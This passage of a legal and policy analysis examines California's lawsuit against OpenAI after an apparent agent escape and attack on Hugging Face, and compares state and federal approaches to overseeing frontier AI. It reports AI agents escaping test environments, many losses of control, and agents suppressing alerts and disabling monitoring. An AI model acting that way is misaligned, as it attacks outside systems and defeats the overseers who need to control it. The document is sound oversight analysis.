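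The agreements seem to have been of limited use in 2026. Bonta said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). His existing relationship with the company may have helped, but he still needed a subpoena to demand records. A committee's power to halt releases also does little about damage a model causes while the company is testing it.

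Other developers would be harder to pressure in this way. MLex reported that in 2025 Bonta and Jennings told OpenAI's board that deploying AI safely was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission". They couldn't have written that to Google, Meta or Anthropic, none of which started as a charity. With any developer, though, an AG's office can hire the expertise it lacks. Jennings retained independent lawyers and the financial adviser Moelis, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*. An AG could presumably hire AI researchers too, although many of the best-informed ones work for the companies.

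### Investigating and suing

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026. He served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that fifteen states had joined in a letter demanding answers from the company. Ignoring a letter carries less legal risk for a company than ignoring a subpoena.

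A subpoena also reaches further than the outside investigation OpenAI allowed. METR and Redwood Research could examine only 18 days of activity. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. An AG would want to know both when deciding whether to sue.

On 16 November, about four months after the attack, Bonta sued OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its for-profit company in San Francisco Superior Court. He relied on two old and very general areas of law. The Unfair Competition Law (UCL) bans unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. Public nuisance law lets a court stop conduct that unreasonably interferes with a right of the whole community, such as polluting a river that a town uses.

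No court has yet ruled on the allegations in California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. He also alleges that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He says OpenAI answered the subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

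The number 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted as losing control, which could range from an agent opening a forbidden web page to another attack like the one on Hugging Face. Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving the September subpoena, which isn't long for a large and sensitive request. If OpenAI is withholding records, he can ask a judge to order the company to produce them, and OpenAI would risk being held in contempt if it defied the order.

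OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Having the same problem as competitors isn't much of a defence, as the tugboat owners found, but it could matter if OpenAI can show that nobody yet knows how to contain such models reliably.

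Bonta discussed the case in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No ruling was public by early December. Defendants in California usually have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

The complaint's title cites the UCL and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. This is a little surprising, because SB 53 penalises exactly the kind of failure Bonta alleges. He claims that OpenAI lacked the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). One likely reason is that SB 53's enforcement clause offers the AG only a civil penalty, whereas a court can issue an injunction under the UCL. The complaint could still rely on SB 53, since a breach of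 another statute can count as an "unlawful" practice under the UCL.

Other states have also turned to general law. Boone reports that at least eight were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. The Florida Attorney General's suit likewise combined claims of deceptive practices and public nuisance.

How much AI expertise the California case will need depends on the claim. For deception, Bonta has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that any particular customer relied on them. That mostly means comparing what the company said with its internal records, and its own admissions count as evidence against it. The claim that its testing was unfair or a nuisance is harder, because it raises the same technical questions about isolation and monitoring as a negligence case. But a judge would probably answer them, because the California Supreme Court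 held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that there is no right to a jury when the government seeks penalties and an injunction under the UCL.

The nuisance claim also has a legal weakness. A public nuisance has to affect a community or a considerable number of people, and the best-documented victim here is one company. Bonta argues that a future loss of control could threaten almost anything connected to the internet. That may well be true, but for the argument to succeed, a court would have to accept a risk of future attacks as the harm.

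### What a judge could order

A judge could order OpenAI to keep test environments off the internet, to have someone verify this before each dangerous test, and to run monitoring that can stop agents while they are acting. OpenAI has already offered some of this. In August it promised more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and more computing power for monitoring its models' written reasoning, according to *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). If a court ordered OpenAI to keep those promises, it could punish the company for breaking them.

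Such an order has to be specific, because a court can't fairly hold a company in contempt for failing to be "adequately safe". But specific technical instructions go out of date, and an order written for today's agents might do little about next year's. The judge can modify an order, though each change takes time and probably another argument between experts. Requiring a result, such as no unauthorised access to outside systems, would last longer but give OpenAI less guidance on how to comply.

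Because injunctions are meant to prevent future wrongs, OpenAI can also argue that it has already fixed what went wrong. Bonta can point to the company's October report, described by Boone, that agents used inside OpenAI had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If he asked for a temporary injunction, *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) would help him. Under that decision, courts presume that the public interest outweighs the defendant's when a public body will probably win a case under a law that provides for injunctions. This is the closest an attorney general can get to quick enforcement before harm occurs, but it still requires enough evidence to show a probable win, and OpenAI has most of that evidence.

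Judges would need someone else to check compliance. The UCL allows a court to appoint a receiver, and a judge or a settlement could provide for an independent monitor with access to OpenAI's logs and staff. The monitor's quality would matter. A 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to hire outside assessors to check its privacy programme. One of them, PricewaterhouseCoopers, reported in 2017 that the controls were working effectively, more than a year after Facebook had learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained its users' data. A monitor for a frontier developer would have a harder technical job and need the freedom to run tests that the company hadn't chosen.

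Public nuisance cases can take almost two decades. Santa Clara County sued the makers of lead paint in 2000, and other California cities and counties joined. An appeal court largely upheld their win in *People v. ConAgra* (2017), and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. AI models will have changed greatly long before a case like that ends, so a temporary injunction or an early settlement probably matters more than the final judgment.

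### How large the penalties could be

| Law | Maximum penalty | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% of annual revenue at the $500 million threshold; 0.002% of $50 billion |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model; 30% for later violations | $10 million, then $30 million, for a $100 million model |
| UCL | $2,500 per violation for each defendant | $200,000 for 80 violations; $44 million for 17,600 |

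SB 53's maximum penalty is too small to deter a leading developer by itself, unless a court finds a great many violations. SB 1047's penalties would have risen with the cost of training, reaching $100 million for a first violation involving a $1 billion training run. They would have applied to safety breaches only once harm had happened or was imminent.

The UCL figure is small, but the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of the 80 admitted losses of control, each defendant would pay at most $200,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions the agents took in the Hugging Face attack, the maximum would be $44 million. Counting deceptive statements by the number of people they reached could bring the total to $2.5 billion for a million people.

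Courts have accepted large counts of violations before. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the California AG's case over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, an appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties. It let the state count some 240,000 misleading communications, at $1,250 each. The constitutional ban on excessive fines limits the total, and judges often impose less than the maximum. Florida can seek up to $10,000 per violation in its own suit, PPC Land reports, and the total would also depend on the count.

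Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. Those profits could exceed all of these penalties, but he would have to show which of them came from unsafe testing. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet released the most capable model involved in the attack, so it had earned nothing from selling it.

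## Giving the technical judgement to a specialist office, private verifiers or a federal body

Bonta's lawyers had to build a technical case against OpenAI with no specialist AI regulator to help them. Several newer laws and proposals would give some of that work to people with more AI expertise. For each one, it matters who writes the standard, who employs the experts, who can make a company hand over information, who pays, and who still has to sue.

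### New York's two offices

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version relied heavily on the AG, who would have received incident reports, as would the state's homeland security division, and could have sought penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. As under SB 1047, a court enforcing that ban would have had to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release.

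Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amend it in the new year to bring it closer to SB 53, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The amendments removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. They also created an office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

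The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) describes how the two offices will divide the work. Large developers register with DIGIT and pay fees that fund the state's oversight. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that one happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it did. DIGIT can itself impose penalties for some disclosure and payment failures. The AG can sue a large developer that hides an incident or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or about following its own framework.

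The "reasonably believe" wording partly addresses Arnold and Llerena's complaint about SB 53, because a developer can't delay its report until it finishes investigating. But the wording doesn't help with incidents outside the legal definition.

Housing this work in a financial regulator makes some sense, because the department already charges companies for the cost of supervising them and enforces its own cybersecurity rules. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. But DIGIT was not given the main job planned for California's abandoned Frontier Model Division, since each developer in New York still writes the framework it has to follow.

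The AG, Letitia James, is separately adding expertise through an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which she announced on 17 November 2026. The unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical help to other investigations, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). James (2026), in *Here’s What My Office Did This Week*, placed it in her Economic Justice Division, where it will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology. Its head, Cristy Phillips, was previously a special counsel in the same division, and the unit was still hiring when James announced it. If it ends up employing mostly lawyers, it may still be able to handle cases about missed deadlines and false statements, but a dispute over whether a model had long-range autonomy would need people who can design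 and interpret tests of AI models.

Illinois gets its expertise from outside auditors. Its SB 315, enacted in 2026, largely copies SB 53 but requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), auditors can see all the material they reasonably need and must describe any significant departure from the law. The state's AG and emergency management agency can read the reports. The Illinois AG could therefore learn of a breach before it causes harm, and Bonta had no comparable way to do this. But the audit checks compliance, so a company with a vague framework could pass it easily.

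*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the centre-right American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against writing technical requirements into a statute, but a weaker one against letting an expert office set them, since the office could revise its rules every few months.

Even a transparency law needs officials who can tell whether a disclosure is true. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), asks what California must build to check developers' claims under SB 53. They want the state to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. They add that officials implementing the law will have to decide matters such as how detailed a framework should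 be and how to sort urgent incident reports from the rest.

The contributors' later careers show who else hires people with these skills. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led Newsom's 2025 working group, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who sat on the report's advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen went to California's OES. Cuéllar and Ball moved after their work on the report ended, so their moves are weak evidence of bias, but they are relevant because the report favours letting companies design their own risk management.

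### Private verifiers

If the state can't hire enough experts, it could approve private organisations that can. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the academic case in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their scheme, the government decides what outcomes it wants, licenses private regulators to achieve them, and requires every company to buy the services of one. The private regulators compete for business, so they have a reason to invent cheaper and better ways of checking AI systems, and they can pay salaries that a government can't. The government has to check only whether the regulators deliver those outcomes.

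California considered a voluntary version, SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney carried in 2025 for Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. Under the bill's first text that dealt with AI, the AG would have approved private bodies for three years at a time (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Each body would have certified models under its own plan for limiting risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape human control, and would have withdrawn certificates from models that fell short.

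Developers would have volunteered for certification in return for protection in lawsuits. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues the developer. The first AI version made certification an affirmative defence, so the developer could have defeated the claim by showing its certificate, even if it had been careless. A later text created only a rebuttable presumption, under which the court would assume that the developer took reasonable care unless the hospital proved otherwise. This gave developers much less protection, because a plaintiff in a negligence case has to prove carelessness anyway.

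The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supported a later version of the bill, argued correctly that independent experts could keep technical standards up to date more easily than a statute could. But a verifier might not be strict, because a developer that chooses and pays its own verifier can switch to another if the first is too demanding. Credit rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities whose issuers were paying them.

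*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Random assignment would achieve less in frontier AI, where there are few qualified evaluators, and rechecking an AI evaluation is harder than rechecking a pollution reading. Central payment seems easier to copy. In its June 2026 policy framework, which the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer.

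Legal protection for certified developers would also have weakened the incentive that Weil hopes liability will create, because a certified company might reasonably do no more than its verifier requires.

Someone also has to judge the verifiers, and under the first AI version of SB 813 the AG would have decided whether an applicant's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk" from the models it certified. Although the bill was meant to relieve prosecutors and judges of technical questions, the AG would have had to start by assessing methods for controlling catastrophic risk before anyone knew whether they worked. That is harder than almost anything SB 53 requires of an AG.

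McNerney changed who would do the job several times. By January 2026 the bill gave it to a new state commission, according to the Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). By July the plan was for a commission of seven members, one of them the AG or a delegate. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set standards for AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. That was a fair criticism of such a broad bill, but it would be less fair of a body that dealt only with frontier models. Legislators then dropped the commission as well.

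CIO Dive reported that Newsom signed what remained of the bill on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for approving independent verification organisations. These organisations may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. No developer has to hire one, and in a lawsuit an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome. With the legal protection gone, few developers seem likely to volunteer unless customers or insurers start asking for verification. The agency will also need its own technical staff, because applicants must submit the tests and methods they propose to use.

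Other states have been cautious too. Virginia ordered only a study of whether to license verifiers, according to the Virginia Legislative Information System, and Connecticut chose a pilot programme.

California may soon go much further than SB 813. A week after signing it, Newsom responded to the summer's rogue AI incidents with an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out the resulting recommendations. The state would set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Hadfield was one of four outside experts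 who advised on the report, and compulsory verification is closer to her original scheme than SB 813 is.

A shutdown power would also let officials act before an AG had gathered the evidence for a temporary injunction. The company would presumably challenge the order in court, but the model would already be shut down.

Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations. He planned to issue an order the following week so that agencies could start preparing before any of the bills passed, according to KQED's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). He leaves office in January, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign them.

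### A federal body

Opponents of SB 1047 argued in 2024 that the federal government should regulate frontier models, not the states. OpenAI's Jason Kwon wrote to Wiener that the models' implications for national security and competitiveness required federal regulation. Federal agencies have some expertise that a state would struggle to copy. For instance, testing whether a model helps someone build a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge. A single national rule would also spare developers from preparing different reports and audits for each state. Wiener replied that he would have preferred federal legislation, but Congress hadn't acted.

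State attorneys general have since made a similar argument. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, without any federal safety rules to replace them. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected that Congress was proposing to stop the states from acting while failing to act itself. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order favouring a "minimally burdensome" federal regime, as quoted by ML Strategies. A president can't cancel state laws by executive order, although StateScoop describes this one as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. The order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. Skadden warned in January that the department might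 challenge the RAISE Act.

The most detailed federal alternative is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. It would preempt state regulation of frontier AI for three years. In exchange, large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier twice a year and give it prompt access to staff and unredacted records. The verifier would assess both whether the developer's framework was adequate and whether the developer had followed it. This goes beyond SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's compliance audits. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the verifiers, review their findings, and refer possible violations to the US Attorney General.

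| | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | California (SB 813 as signed) | Great American AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the standard | Each developer | Each developer | Verifiers propose methods; a state agency approves the verifiers | Each developer, but a verifier judges whether its framework is adequate |
| Who has the technical staff | DIGIT and the AG's new unit | Private auditors | Private verifiers | Private verifiers and the federal Center |
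| Who can demand information | DIGIT through mandatory reports; the AG by subpoena | Auditors, and the AG | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Licensed verifiers |
| Who pays | Large developers, through fees | Large developers | Developers that take part | Developers for verifiers; taxpayers for the Center |
| Who sues | New York's AG | Illinois's AG | Nobody, for refusing an audit | The US Attorney General |

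The federal draft would still refer cases to government lawyers, but those lawyers would answer to the president. If the US Attorney General ignored a referral, preemption could prevent a state from bringing the case itself. This is a serious drawback when the president wants as little regulation as possible. State attorneys general have political motives too, but there are many of them, and most are elected separately from the governor.

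Some federal proposals would not displace the states. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill requiring developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before release. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for similarly strict rules in June 2026, although his company had told California two years earlier that the state didn't need a Frontier Model Division. The Assembly committee quotes Amodei's proposal to model AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory third-party testing and the power to block a release.

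By mid-November 2026 the Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft, and its sponsors expected to divide it among several committees. A coalition of state lawmakers had urged Congress to reject it. The three states' frontier AI laws remained in place.

People who say that states shouldn't regulate frontier AI may mean that states lack the competence, or that they lack the authority. Competence depends largely on money and hiring. The draft act would authorise $100 million a year for the federal Center, about fourteen times what California's Justice Department expected to spend on building its own AI expertise. But the Center would have much more to do, including assessing foreign AI systems. A state that mainly checks whether companies report honestly needs far fewer specialists, and it could cite the Center's test results in court.

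Congress and the courts decide how much authority states have. Until Congress preempts state law, the Justice Department needs another legal objection, such as that the law burdens interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The justices disagreed about the reasoning, but the result suggests that a state has considerable freedom to regulate what companies sell there. Rules about how a developer tests a model internally, possibly in another state, might be harder to defend.

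Someone who believes that the best experts are federal can still support letting states sue. The 2025 moratorium would have taken away the states' authority without adding any federal expertise. Congress could instead write one technical standard and let both levels of government enforce it. It did this for children's online privacy in 1998, when it put the Federal Trade Commission in charge of the rules, preempted inconsistent state laws, and allowed state attorneys general to sue companies that broke the federal rules.
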